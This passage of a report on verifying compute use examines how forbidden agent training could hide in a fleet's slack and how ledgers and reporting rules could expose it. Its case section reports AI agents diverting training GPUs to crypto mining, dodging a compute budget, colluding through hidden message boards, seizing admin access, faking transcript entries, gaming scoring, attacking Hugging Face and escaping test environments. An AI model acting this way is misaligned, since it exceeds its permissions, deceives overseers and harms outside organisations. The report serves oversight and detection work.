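| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, final 21 days | Existing model | 113,000 | 190 |
| 8B reasoning model, longest run | Existing model | 250,000 | 86 |
| INTELLECT-3, with trial runs | Existing model | up to 740,000 | 29 |
| Composer 2.5, added training | Existing model | 25–101 million (estimate) | 0.2–0.9 |
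| DeepSeek-V3 | Random weights | 2.8 million | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pre-training | Random weights | 9.1 million (estimate) | 2.4 |

The INTELLECT-3 figure assumes that all 512 chips in the cluster were available for the full two months. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro estimate uses the pre-training formula with 49 billion active parameters and an assumed 30% MFU.

### Building the model first

In early 2025, a rule against agents could have relied on the compute needed to train the underlying model. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million H800-hours for training V3. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1-Zero took 100,000 hours, or 3.75% of V3's pre-training compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. For the released R1, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives about $294,000 for reinforcement learning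 and $5.576 million for the base model. At the $2 an hour implied by the V3 figures, $294,000 would buy 147,000 chip-hours.

Composer 2.5 reverses that proportion, with most of the compute coming after the base model. Other evidence also shows a larger share for reinforcement learning than in R1, though the difference is smaller. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculated how best to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning's share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny, so the result is weak evidence of the share at a frontier developer.

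The compute needed to produce a base model is now hardly an obstacle to a forbidden run. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4's weights, and pre-training a model of that size would take about 0.4% of the example fleet's compute for a quarter. A developer could also start from its own permitted general model. An inspector should therefore assume that a forbidden run starts from a finished base model and compare the slack with the compute needed for agent training alone.

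### Why the yardsticks could be too low or too high

Published figures usually cover only the run that worked. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning out of about 53,000 in total, excluding tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. The share left out of such figures varies widely. Failed runs, calibration and pilots took only about 1,000 of the 48,000 hours in the original experiments of *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took at most a quarter of the more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their study, and final runs at OpenAI took about a tenth of R&D compute spending. A forbidden project that had to do its own research could need several times the hours in the table.

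It might also be able to copy other developers' methods. Denain and Wu expected developers that follow the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from others what works. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, so the evidence from company spending is weak. Training recipes are openly available, however, and Khatri and colleagues predicted the result of their longest run from its first 50,000 hours, which suggests that a developer using a stable recipe can avoid some expensive trials.

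Training on harder tasks takes more compute. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that tasks at the edge of a frontier model's ability may need more than a million output tokens per attempt. If the model learns only whether it succeeded, each attempt gives it at most one bit of information. The essay estimates that the model gains roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as in pre-training.

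Even so, one percent of the example fleet would cover about 20 million attempts of a million tokens each by a model with 49 billion active parameters. Generating a token and then training on it takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter, so each attempt takes 3.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 1.1 chip-hours at 10% MFU. This estimate ignores the extra arithmetic that long texts require. At INTELLECT-3's 4,096 attempts per step, 20 million attempts would be enough for about 4,800 steps. Khatri and colleagues' longest run had 7,400 steps, but each step had far fewer and much shorter attempts.

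Specialists disagree about where costs are heading. Lambert said in a talk on 20 November 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, that complete training of this kind at the frontier was rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that data on scaling reinforcement learning is thin and that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Both can be right, because the best agents may cost more each year while last year's become cheaper to reproduce. The second trend matters more for a rule that forbids general agents at any level of ability.

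### The share of the fleet in each kind of slack

The estimates for each kind of slack have wide ranges.

If availability matched Delta's, broken chips could make up 0.6% of the example fleet. Standbys at ByteDance's rate would add 0.4%, for a low figure of 1%. The high figure is 11%, for a fleet consisting entirely of 72-chip racks with two spare trays each. Both figures exclude chips without power.

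Off-peak capacity could be close to zero if the operator gives every free chip to research, because those hours then count as research. If half the fleet serves users and 44% of that half is free on average, as in the calculation from Alibaba's data, off-peak capacity is 22% of the fleet. With DeepSeek's load curve, it would be 9%.

Failed experiments and abandoned runs are already in the research total, which leaves only the time that declared final runs lose to crashes. Final runs take about 5% of the example fleet at OpenAI's ratio and 11% at MiniMax's. If they lose between 1.7% of their time to crashes, as on Lablup's cluster, and 28%, as in the worst worked example, the loss is 0.1% to 3% of the fleet. Some of this loss may also be in the research total, depending on how the developer keeps its accounts.

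Research other than final runs takes 39% of the fleet at MiniMax's ratio and 45% at OpenAI's. The range is narrow because both figures are calculated with half the fleet doing research and development. A developer with fewer customers would use a larger share of its fleet for this research.

### How usable the slack is

Broken chips can't contribute to a training run, so the usable spares fall to 0.4% of the fleet in the low case. In the high case, if 3.3% of the fleet is broken and the rest of the 11% is healthy, 7.7% is usable.

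Healthy spares are scattered across a fleet, but distance is less of an obstacle in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. The chips that generate attempts mostly don't need the fast connections to each other that the chips updating the model do. In INTELLECT-3's training, 44 of the 60 nodes generated attempts. Cursor generated attempts for Composer 2 in clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct link to the training cluster. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes an earlier system that overlaps transfers between distant machines with computation, which removes most of the delay.

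Poor coordination can still slow training considerably. Each step of INTELLECT-3's training took about 1,500 seconds on 480 chips, or 200 chip-hours. When the generating chips could not load new weights partway through an attempt, each step took more than twice as long. Senghaas and colleagues measured this on a single well-connected cluster, which only roughly represents scattered chips, but the result supports a discount of about half. Cursor's experience suggests the real loss could be much smaller.

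Off-peak chips are available for hours at a time, but each restart uses up some of that time. A 31-minute restart like Lablup's would take up 6% of an eight-hour night but 26% of a two-hour gap. Developers already plan for such interruptions. The DeepSeek-V4 report describes a service that generates attempts and can be interrupted by more urgent work, and *RLBoost* (2025) tested reinforcement learning on cloud chips that the provider could take back. DeepSeek's night-time training shows that off-peak chips can do this work. With an eight-hour night and the same halving of speed, a little under half of the off-peak hours count.

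The slack in research clusters can be counted in full because these clusters are large, well connected and already have the software for training. The same is true of chips in final runs, although much of the time lost to crashes comes in pieces of less than an hour.

| Kind of slack | Share of the fleet | Share after discount | FLOP in 90 days at 10% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare and broken chips | 1%–11% | 0.2%–3.9% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ – 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
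| Off-peak capacity | 0%–22% | 0%–10% | 0 – 7.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Time lost from final runs | 0.1%–3% | 0.1%–3% | 6 × 10²³ – 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Research and experiments | 39%–45% | 39%–45% | 3.0 × 10²⁶ – 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

The high figures can't all be true of one fleet, because the spares must come from the same chips that serve users and do research, so the table has no total.

Research hours could hold between 8 and 39 training efforts the size of Composer 2.5's. The other kinds of slack could hold one only near the top of their ranges, where off-peak capacity could hold a few. These figures assume no checking, but an inspector can verify much of the research. If 90% of the research hours check out, the remaining 10% would deliver about 3.0 × 10²⁵ to 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the same as the highest estimate for spares. Until that much has been verified, checking experiments would usually be a better use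 of the inspector's time than counting spares.

### Varying the assumptions

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is slightly larger than the low estimate for Composer 2.5's added training and close in size to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training. The table shows the share of a fleet's chip-hours that such a run would use in 90 days.

| Fleet, in H100-equivalents | At 1% MFU | At 10% MFU | At 30% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
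| 10,000 | Impossible | Impossible | 43% |
| 100,000 | Impossible | 13% | 4.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 13% | 1.3% | 0.43% |
| 1,743,000 (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 7.5% | 0.75% | 0.25% |
| 7,000,000 (OpenAI, end of 2026, if it quadruples) | 1.9% | 0.19% | 0.06% |

If only half of the slack is usable, the run needs twice the share. The MFU matters more, changing that share by a factor of 30 between the first column and the last. Fleet size also matters a lot, but an inspector who has counted the chips knows it.

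The size of the forbidden run matters more than any other assumption. The 32-billion-parameter coding agent and the high estimate for Composer 2.5 differ by a factor of about 25,000 in chip-hours. If a rule doesn't specify which of these runs it is meant to stop, better measurements of MFU or spare chips can't make up for that. Once the rule specifies the size, an inspector can avoid much of the uncertainty about MFU by comparing chip-hours with those recorded for similar runs, adjusting for the type of chip. The inspector needs to work from FLOP mainly when the developer has published no chip-hours, as with Composer 2.5.

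The same table shows that if a fleet quadruples in a year, a run of fixed size takes up about a quarter of its earlier share. The share should change less for runs that keep up with the frontier, because Epoch AI estimates that the largest language-model training runs grow by a factor of four to five each year, similar to the growth of OpenAI's computing power. Cursor and SpaceXAI are already training a larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute of Composer 2.5. On the estimates above, that would be 1 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 5% to 18% of the example fleet's quarter even at 30% MFU. Slack of one percent could not hold that run, but as fleets grow it could hold more runs of the older sizes.

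Each kind of slack also stops mattering for a given run below some fleet size, because it could not supply enough compute for the run by itself within 90 days. The figures below use the high shares after discount, so they err on the side of caution.

| Kind of slack | 113,000 chip-hours (Olmo 3.1, final 21 days) | 28 million chip-hours (10²⁵ FLOP at 10% MFU) | 101 million chip-hours (Composer 2.5, high estimate) |
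|---|---|---|---|
| Spare and broken chips | 1,400 chips | 340,000 | 1.2 million |
| Off-peak capacity | 500 | 130,000 | 450,000 |
| Time lost from final runs | 1,700 | 410,000 | 1.5 million |
| Research and experiments | 120 | 29,000 | 100,000 |

Any serious AI developer would have enough chips to hide the smallest run in any of these kinds of slack. For the run of 10²⁵ FLOP, an inspector could ignore spares in a fleet of 200,000 chips but would still have to examine research and quiet hours. At the low shares, a fleet would need about 6.5 million chips to hide that run in spares, and 16 million to hide it in crash losses. Records of actual breakdowns and restarts would therefore let an inspector drop these two kinds of slack from most investigations.

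The sizes fall to a quarter if a run can continue for a year. They also apply to an operator's total chips across all sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a large training run might be spread across sites with around 5,000 chips each, so an inspector can't exempt a site just because its own slack is too small for such a run.

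## Undeclared work that has been found on shared computers

Calculations can show how much AI training would fit in a cluster's slack, but not whether anyone has used it that way. The closest evidence comes from cases in which people, and lately AI agents, ran unauthorized work on someone else's computers. Most of these cases involve mining, in which a computer earns cryptocurrency by doing huge numbers of calculations for the currency's network. None involved secretly training an AI model. Mining is still a useful comparison because it uses processor time that the owner believes is idle or doing other work.

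### Mining on research supercomputers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for supercomputers at universities. In March 2014, the NSF Office of Inspector General told Congress that a researcher had used more than $150,000 of computer time at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. He said he had been running tests, but neither university had authorized any, and both reported that he might have tried to conceal what he was doing. He lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer, and NSF suspended him government-wide. The case began with "reports" to the Inspector General, whose account does not include their source or how long the mining lasted.

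SpaceX was asking $5 per chip-hour to rent its H200s. At that price, $150,000 would now buy 30,000 chip-hours, enough to train the 32-billion-parameter coding agent seven times. The researcher recovered less than seven cents for every dollar of computer time, so the mining was profitable only because NSF paid for that time.

In February 2018, Russian security officers arrested employees of the nuclear weapons centre in Sarov for mining cryptocurrency on its supercomputer. Fox Business' *Russian nuke researchers arrested for illicit crypto-mining* reports two arrests, while IBTimes UK's *Russian nuclear engineers arrested for using one of country's largest supercomputers* reports "several" and says a spokeswoman did not give a figure. The machine could do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If that rating refers to 64-bit numbers, as supercomputer ratings normally do, 15 to 30 H100s would match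 it.

The centre kept the supercomputer off the internet for security. According to ForkLog's *Nuclear Scientists Arrested in Russia for ‘Bitcoin Mining Plot’*, the attempt to connect it alerted the security department. The spokeswoman said the centre had stopped the employees "in time", so they may have mined very little.

The intrusions of May 2020 were much larger, but their purpose is less certain. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* reported that at least a dozen organizations in the UK, Germany and Switzerland disabled their systems. They included the University of Edinburgh, which shut down ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer, with about 120,000 processor cores. Data Center Dynamics reported that the security team of the European Grid Infrastructure, which coordinates research computing, had found mining software in two of the attacks.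 Nobody published how much mining took place, and ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* noted that the affected centres had released no details of the intrusions.

*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026), a talk by the mathematician who led the University of Bath's response, gave a fuller account six years later. Bath's cluster had 3,000 cores and about 400 users. The attack on it began around 3 May, but Bath learned of it only on the evening of 11 May, from a forwarded email with an uninformative subject line. Late the next afternoon, the system administrator still saw no sign that intruders had taken control of the cluster. By the afternoon of 13 May, the administrator had concluded that intruders had taken control, and Bath took the cluster offline for nine days.

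Davenport and some colleagues doubted that mining was the intruders' real aim and thought it might be camouflage. Another centre had found a file that was probably a toolkit for altering logs. If the mining was camouflage, an inspector who closed the case after finding mining software would have missed the intruders' actual purpose.

### Agents that used computers for something else

In two more recent cases, an AI agent did the unauthorized work. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes training a coding agent, ROME, with reinforcement learning on Alibaba Cloud servers. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the alert times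 with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

The agent had diverted some of the GPUs meant for its own training to mining, although it had not been prompted to do so and its tasks did not require it. The paper does not give the number of GPUs or the hours lost, so the diversion could have taken anything from a few minutes on one server to a noticeable share of a run. It states that the first signal "came not from training curves". The training logs contained the evidence, but nobody had looked for it there until the firewall alert.

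The other case, a tiny one, appears in *RSIGym* (2026), which describes a test environment for AI agents that do AI research. Each agent has a fixed computing budget. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found a way to query other models without drawing on its budget. It made 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06, before a second AI agent reported it and the researchers stopped the run. The second agent had been monitoring everything the first one did, as well as its spending. The requests would not have shown up in the spending record alone, because they did not change the first agent's balance.

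### OpenAI's research computers in July 2026

The largest case began when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim appears to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring software.

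The evidence for the agents' actions against OpenAI's own computers comes from OpenAI, because METR did not investigate those actions. According to the company's technical report, agents gained administrator access on 26 June to an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and by 29 June they were running commands on it. On 19 July, other agents took full control of a research cluster that hosted virtual machines. During the clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

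OpenAI had several earlier warnings. An internal team noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incidents did not know about the messages or grasp what they meant. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the package server and it went down. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and 22 days after the network alert.

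The published accounts of the episode count agents and messages, not chip-hours, and describe no secret training run. The case is relevant to an inspector because the agents did much of their unauthorized work on computing time that OpenAI had properly assigned to them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they pooled work and computing power across separate tests, and that some stopped working on their own tasks. A job register would have correctly listed all of this as cybersecurity evaluation.

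An operator can therefore give an inspector a wrong account of its chips in good faith. Interviews with staff would not have corrected the account, since the staff on call had looked at the activity and let it continue. Chip-hours should count the same in the balance whether or not an employee ordered the work. If the rule forbids training general agents, and an agent starts such a run by itself, the run violates the rule just as much as if a manager had approved it. An operator that had to answer only for work its employees ordered would also have less reason to watch its agents.

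The episode also casts doubt on the agents' own records. METR found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined contained faked entries, in which the recorded command was not the one that ran. All the fakes it noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out better ones that it had missed. OpenAI, however, states in its technical report that no attempt it observed to manipulate records of tool use had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs or periods. METR could not resolve the difference because it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Until the difference is resolved, an inspector should check an agent's transcript against a record that the agent could not access.

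### What exposed each case

| Case | Known scale | Known duration | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF supercomputers | Over $150,000 of computer time | Not published | Reports to the Inspector General |
| Sarov | One supercomputer, share used unknown | Not published | An attempt to connect it to the internet |
| European supercomputers | At least a dozen organizations, share used unknown | At Bath, about ten days | At Bath, a warning from other centres |
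| ROME | Not published | Intermittent, over several runs | Firewall alerts |
| RSIGym | $0.06 of model use | Part of one run | A monitoring agent |
| OpenAI | About 1,200 agents on the message board in July | 68 days, with a break | Security alerts and an outage |

Network and account alarms led to most of the discoveries. They exposed the miners at Sarov and the ROME agent, and one of them finally prompted OpenAI to act. In Europe, colleagues passed the warning to Edinburgh through the German centre at Jülich and two national branches of the supercomputer maker Cray. Chance played a part at OpenAI, because the outage was a side effect of heavy use. If the agents had sent fewer requests, the package server might have stayed up and the July investigation might have started later.

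No published account describes anyone discovering undeclared work through a bill or a power meter. This is weak evidence against either method, since none of the accounts describes anyone using a power meter to look for such work. The lack of discoveries is also unsurprising, because these machines are supposed to be busy and total power use doesn't show what they are running. Software that recognizes types of work from a chip's detailed readings might have done better.

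The size of a theft had little to do with how quickly it was found. In *RSIGym*, researchers stopped an agent after six cents of use because a monitor was reading its every action, whereas about 1,200 agents at OpenAI continued for days. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate after it knew what to look for, so the monitors might do less well against something new.

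An inspector can't count on network alarms to expose hidden training. A cryptocurrency miner has to connect to the internet to collect coins, and OpenAI's agents were looking for answers online. But a developer that trains a model on its own chips, with data it already holds, may need no outside connection. The internal traffic from hidden training would look like the traffic from the permitted training next to it.

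### Why the known cases are a poor sample

The known cases probably over-represent work that set off an alarm or broke something, and their number is no basis for estimating how many others went undetected. Two companies later searched for cases they had missed, and both found some. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked whether its own models had ever escaped from test environments. It found that several had, as early as April 2026, and had hacked into three organizations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI reviewed old training records with improved monitors and found rare cases of agents setting up their own channels of communication. Neither company was looking for stolen chip time, but both searches suggest that an inspector should ask for a review of past records as well as current ones.

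The measured cases are also small. A forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 28 million chip-hours at 10% MFU, more than 900 times what the value of the NSF researcher's computer time would buy today. A thief who took that much would almost certainly disrupt other people's jobs and provoke complaints, but an operator could schedule the same run in the ordinary way without unexpected disruption to anyone's job.

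The biggest difference between these cases and the one an inspector has to worry about is that the operator wasn't hiding the work. Someone was acting against the operator's wishes in every case. The operator wanted to find the culprit and had every log it needed, yet Bath took ten days and OpenAI took weeks. An operator that hides the work itself controls the scheduler's records, the firewall and the alerts, and its security team may have instructions to leave the project alone. The inspector sees only the records the operator hands over, unless some of them come from equipment the operator can't alter.

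An operator's secret would be harder to keep than a lone miner's in one respect, because a large training project needs engineers, and some of them may object. People spoke to a reporter about a much smaller matter, the Superalignment team's share of OpenAI's chips. This protection weakens as AI agents take over more of the work, as they already have at OpenAI, so a future project might need far fewer people who could report it.

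## Records that would account for idle and spent chip-hours

Operators already keep much of the information an inspector would need, because engineers use it to run the fleet and accountants use it to pay for the chips. But it is stored in separate systems, and nobody designed their records to add up to the fleet's total chip-hours.

### What operators already record

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
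|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips there are, where they are and their serial numbers | Whether a chip was working |
| Scheduler log | Which job held which servers, and when | What the job computed, or why |
| Repair tickets | When staff removed a server, the fault they found and when it returned | Whether the server could still have computed |
| Bills and leases | Who paid for which chips, and for which dates | What a company did on chips it owns |
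| Power readings | Whether the chips were busy | Which model or task kept them busy |
| Checkpoints | What a model could do at one point in its training | Work that saved no checkpoint |

The scheduler log is the most useful of these records because it connects servers to jobs. Meta's research clusters use Slurm, a common scheduler, which gives each job a status such as completed, cancelled, failed, pre-empted or timed out. The status describes how a job ended, but not why someone started it. One job number can cover several attempts, because Meta's system restarts a job under the same number when a failed health check ends it. Long training runs also span several jobs, which Kokolis and colleagues group into a "job run", so a ledger would need a run number to link them.

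Repair records can disagree even when everyone has been honest. When a Meta server lost contact with one of its GPUs, the GPU logged no matching error in 57% of cases on the larger cluster and 37% on the smaller one. An inspector who accepted only tickets with the GPU's own error code would reject many real faults. The diagnosis can also be wrong. One common alarm goes off when a chip has waited several minutes for the others to finish a shared operation. It looks like a network fault, but the cause may be another chip stuck loading data. Tickets should include the raw result of the failed test as well as the engineer's explanation.

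The biggest gap is in the time that crashes cost, which Kokolis and colleagues had no reliable way to track across Meta's clusters. A scheduler can't supply the figure, because it knows that a job is running but not which training step the job has reached. The training program does know. If it logged the step it resumed from after every crash, the operator could calculate

**repeated chip-hours = (last step before the crash − step of the checkpoint) × hours per step × chips**

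If a run on 1,000 chips takes six seconds a step, crashes at step 10,400 and resumes from step 10,000, it repeats 40 minutes of work, or 667 chip-hours. Google, at least, already collects this kind of data because it needs it to calculate runtime goodput.

### Job-level control at OpenAI

OpenAI has built a central system that tracks each research job, though for safety rather than accounting. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research workload in which a model produces output, including data processing and generating attempts for training and evaluation. It can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

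A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism. Monitoring software sends Control Room the job number of any job that has to stop. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This default covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research.

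An operator that can refuse a request by job number can presumably also count the requests each job makes. That count would be especially informative about agent training, since reinforcement learning needs a constant supply of model output. It would be less informative about pre-training on existing text, which needs no model output, and it would omit chips that had no job. Control Room makes it hard to argue that a frontier developer couldn't track its research by job, though it is not a record of chip-hours.

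### A ledger for each kind of slack

A ledger for the whole fleet would record every chip-hour in exactly one entry, so that the entries add up to the total. Each entry would list the chips' serial numbers and a start and end time. The other fields would depend on the kind of slack.

| Kind of slack | Fields | What an inspector can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Spare and broken chips | State of the chip, repair ticket | Whether the operator has counted a chip as both spare and broken |
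| Off-peak servers | Traffic, time of each reassignment, next job | Which chips left the service at night, and what they did next |
| Failed and abandoned runs | Run number, parent run, stopping reason, retained checkpoints | What the run produced, and whether a later run used it |
| Research jobs | Owner, purpose, starting model, training environment, size | Whether the work could have produced a general agent |

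The serial number matters most for spares, because a chip can be in only one state at a time. For off-peak servers, the important moment is the handover. When a server like those at DeepSeek stops serving the chatbot at night, its chatbot entry ends and an entry under a research job begins, with no unassigned hours in between.

In reinforcement learning, the training environment is the set of tasks a model practises, the tools it can use and how it is scored. This is probably the most informative field for a rule about tools and agents. A model that practises only on X-ray images is likely to remain narrow, while one that spends hours using a computer to do varied office tasks is developing into an agent. The stated purpose is weaker evidence, but the inspector should ask why if a team says it is building a translation tool and the model is practising computer administration.

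The ledger would have many entries but need little storage. If the research half of the example fleet started as many jobs per chip as Meta's larger cluster, it would run about 20 million jobs in 90 days. At a kilobyte per entry, the ledger would take up 20 gigabytes, a small fraction of one checkpoint of the largest K2-Horizon model. Software can fill in the times, serial numbers and job numbers. People would have to fill in only a few fields, and a team could write those once for a whole project or run.

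### A sample entry for an abandoned run

In a hypothetical run, a team uses reinforcement learning to train a tool that repairs database queries, and gives up after three weeks. Each crash loses half an hour of work on average, and each restart takes ten minutes.

| Field | Entry | When the operator fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | R-0417 | At the start |
| Owner | Database tools team | At the start |
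| Purpose | Train a tool that repairs faulty database queries | At the start |
| Parent run and starting model | R-0388, checkpoint at step 12,000 | At the start |
| Training environment | 40,000 repair tasks, scored by running the repaired query | At the start |
| Size | 2,048 H100s in 256 servers, with serial numbers | At the start, with later replacements added |
| First and last step | 3 March 2026, 09:00 UTC; 24 March 2026, 09:00 UTC | As each happens |
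| Interruptions | 13 crashes and 2 planned changes of job | As each happens |
| Chip-hours | 1,013,760 on new steps, 13,312 on repeated steps, 5,120 on restarts; total 1,032,192 | At the end |
| Stopping reason | No improvement on test queries after step 3,000 | At the end |
| Retained checkpoints | Steps 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500, 3,000 and 3,400 | As the program saves each one |
| Later use | R-0455 started from step 2,500 | Added on 2 April 2026 |

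Crashes took less than 2% of the chip-hours, so the developer couldn't blame faulty hardware for the million chip-hours it used. The inspector should also look at the parent run, R-0388, because it may have trained a general model with far more compute than R-0417 used.

The last line of the entry is easy to forget, because the team had already given up on the run by the time another run started from one of its checkpoints in April.

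### Fixing entries when the work happens

A developer that describes a run months later knows how it turned out and perhaps which questions the inspector is asking, so it may choose the most convenient description, even without meaning to deceive anyone. An entry is better evidence if the developer wrote it before having a reason to prefer one description to another.

An operator can prove when it wrote an entry without showing it to anyone at the time. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, often called a fingerprint. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly create a second file with the same fingerprint. The operator would calculate a fingerprint of each day's ledger and publish it or file it with the regulator. An inspector who later receives the ledger can recalculate the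 fingerprint, and if the two match, nobody has changed the ledger since that day.

An outsider could guess a very short entry, such as "server idle", by calculating fingerprints for likely phrases until one matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry and keeping the number secret until an inspection.

The operator also needs a way to reveal one entry without revealing the rest. It can combine the fingerprints of single entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint represents the whole day. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The research half of the example fleet would add about 225,000 job entries a day. To prove that one of them was in the day's ledger, the operator would have to reveal only that entry, its random number and 18 other fingerprints.

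The same method works for the snapshots of chip memory that Shavit would compare with training transcripts. The chip's built-in software would pause it at random times and copy the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage. The chip would send only a signed fingerprint of the copy to a server that the inspector trusts, and resume work once the server acknowledged it. In a data centre with no outside connection, the chip could store the fingerprint itself. Shavit's worked example assumes one copy per chip every ten days on average, which would give about 4,300 copies over the three weeks of R-0417.

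Shavit's method needs security features that many existing chips lack. Fingerprinting the ledger needs only ordinary software, so an operator could begin right away.

Honest operators will make mistakes, so the rules should let them correct an entry by adding a dated note and leaving the original in place. A fingerprint can't establish that an entry was true when the operator wrote it. Establishing that takes independent measurements.

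### Legal reporting duties

The EU's AI Act already requires some developers to estimate how much computing went into a model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The European Commission (2025) explains what counts toward the total in its guidelines on general-purpose models.

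| Use of the chips | Must the developer count it? |
|---|---|
| Training that updates the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Exploratory research that contributes only lessons for the researchers | No |
| Synthetic-data experiments that fail and whose results the developer discards | No |
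| Evaluations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |

The general rule is to count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computing for all 100, but if the experiment fails and it discards them all, it doesn't have to count any of that computing. The chips did the same work in both cases, so a record of where the output went is needed to determine how much the developer has to report.

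The guidelines' annex on training compute doesn't mention aborted training runs. Under the general rule, R-0417 probably wouldn't count if no later model used it. Once R-0455 started from R-0417's checkpoint at step 2,500, the computing up to that step would count towards the new model, which is about 745,000 chip-hours if all steps took equally long. The rule is less clear about steps that a developer discards in a rollback, because they updated the model at the time but the final weights don't contain the result.

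The Commission lets developers count the model's operations directly or estimate them from the number of chips, the time, the peak speed and the average utilization. It allows an error of up to 30% of the reported figure with either method. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 10% MFU, 30% is 8.4 million chip-hours, or about 3,900 chips for 90 days. That tolerance is reasonable for assigning a model to a broad class, but if an inspector accounting for chip-hours allowed the same margin, it could hide 74 reinforcement learning runs, each using as many chip-hours as the final 21 days of Olmo 3.1's.

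Agent training that uses little compute can also fall below a separate threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Composer 2.5's added training used about 5.7 times the original model's training compute, far above the threshold. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75%, which would have been far below the threshold if an outside company had done it.

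Developers must also document the computing resources and energy used for each model, and the EU's AI Office can request these documents. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the documentation duty nor the method of counting compute requires a developer to report idle chip-hours or the total chip-hours it uses for research. These exclusions make sense for a law that uses compute as a rough sign of a model's capabilities, but they would leave an inspector without records for much of the largest kind of slack.

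American rules have used a higher threshold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a US executive order that required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, a law from September 2025, uses the same threshold and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 doesn't require them to account for idle chips or research hours either.

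These thresholds give developers a reason to keep compute totals for each model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, unlike the company's older Preparedness Framework, relies on legal compute thresholds. To apply the newer framework, OpenAI has to know roughly how much compute each large model has used.

### Secrecy, paperwork and chilled research

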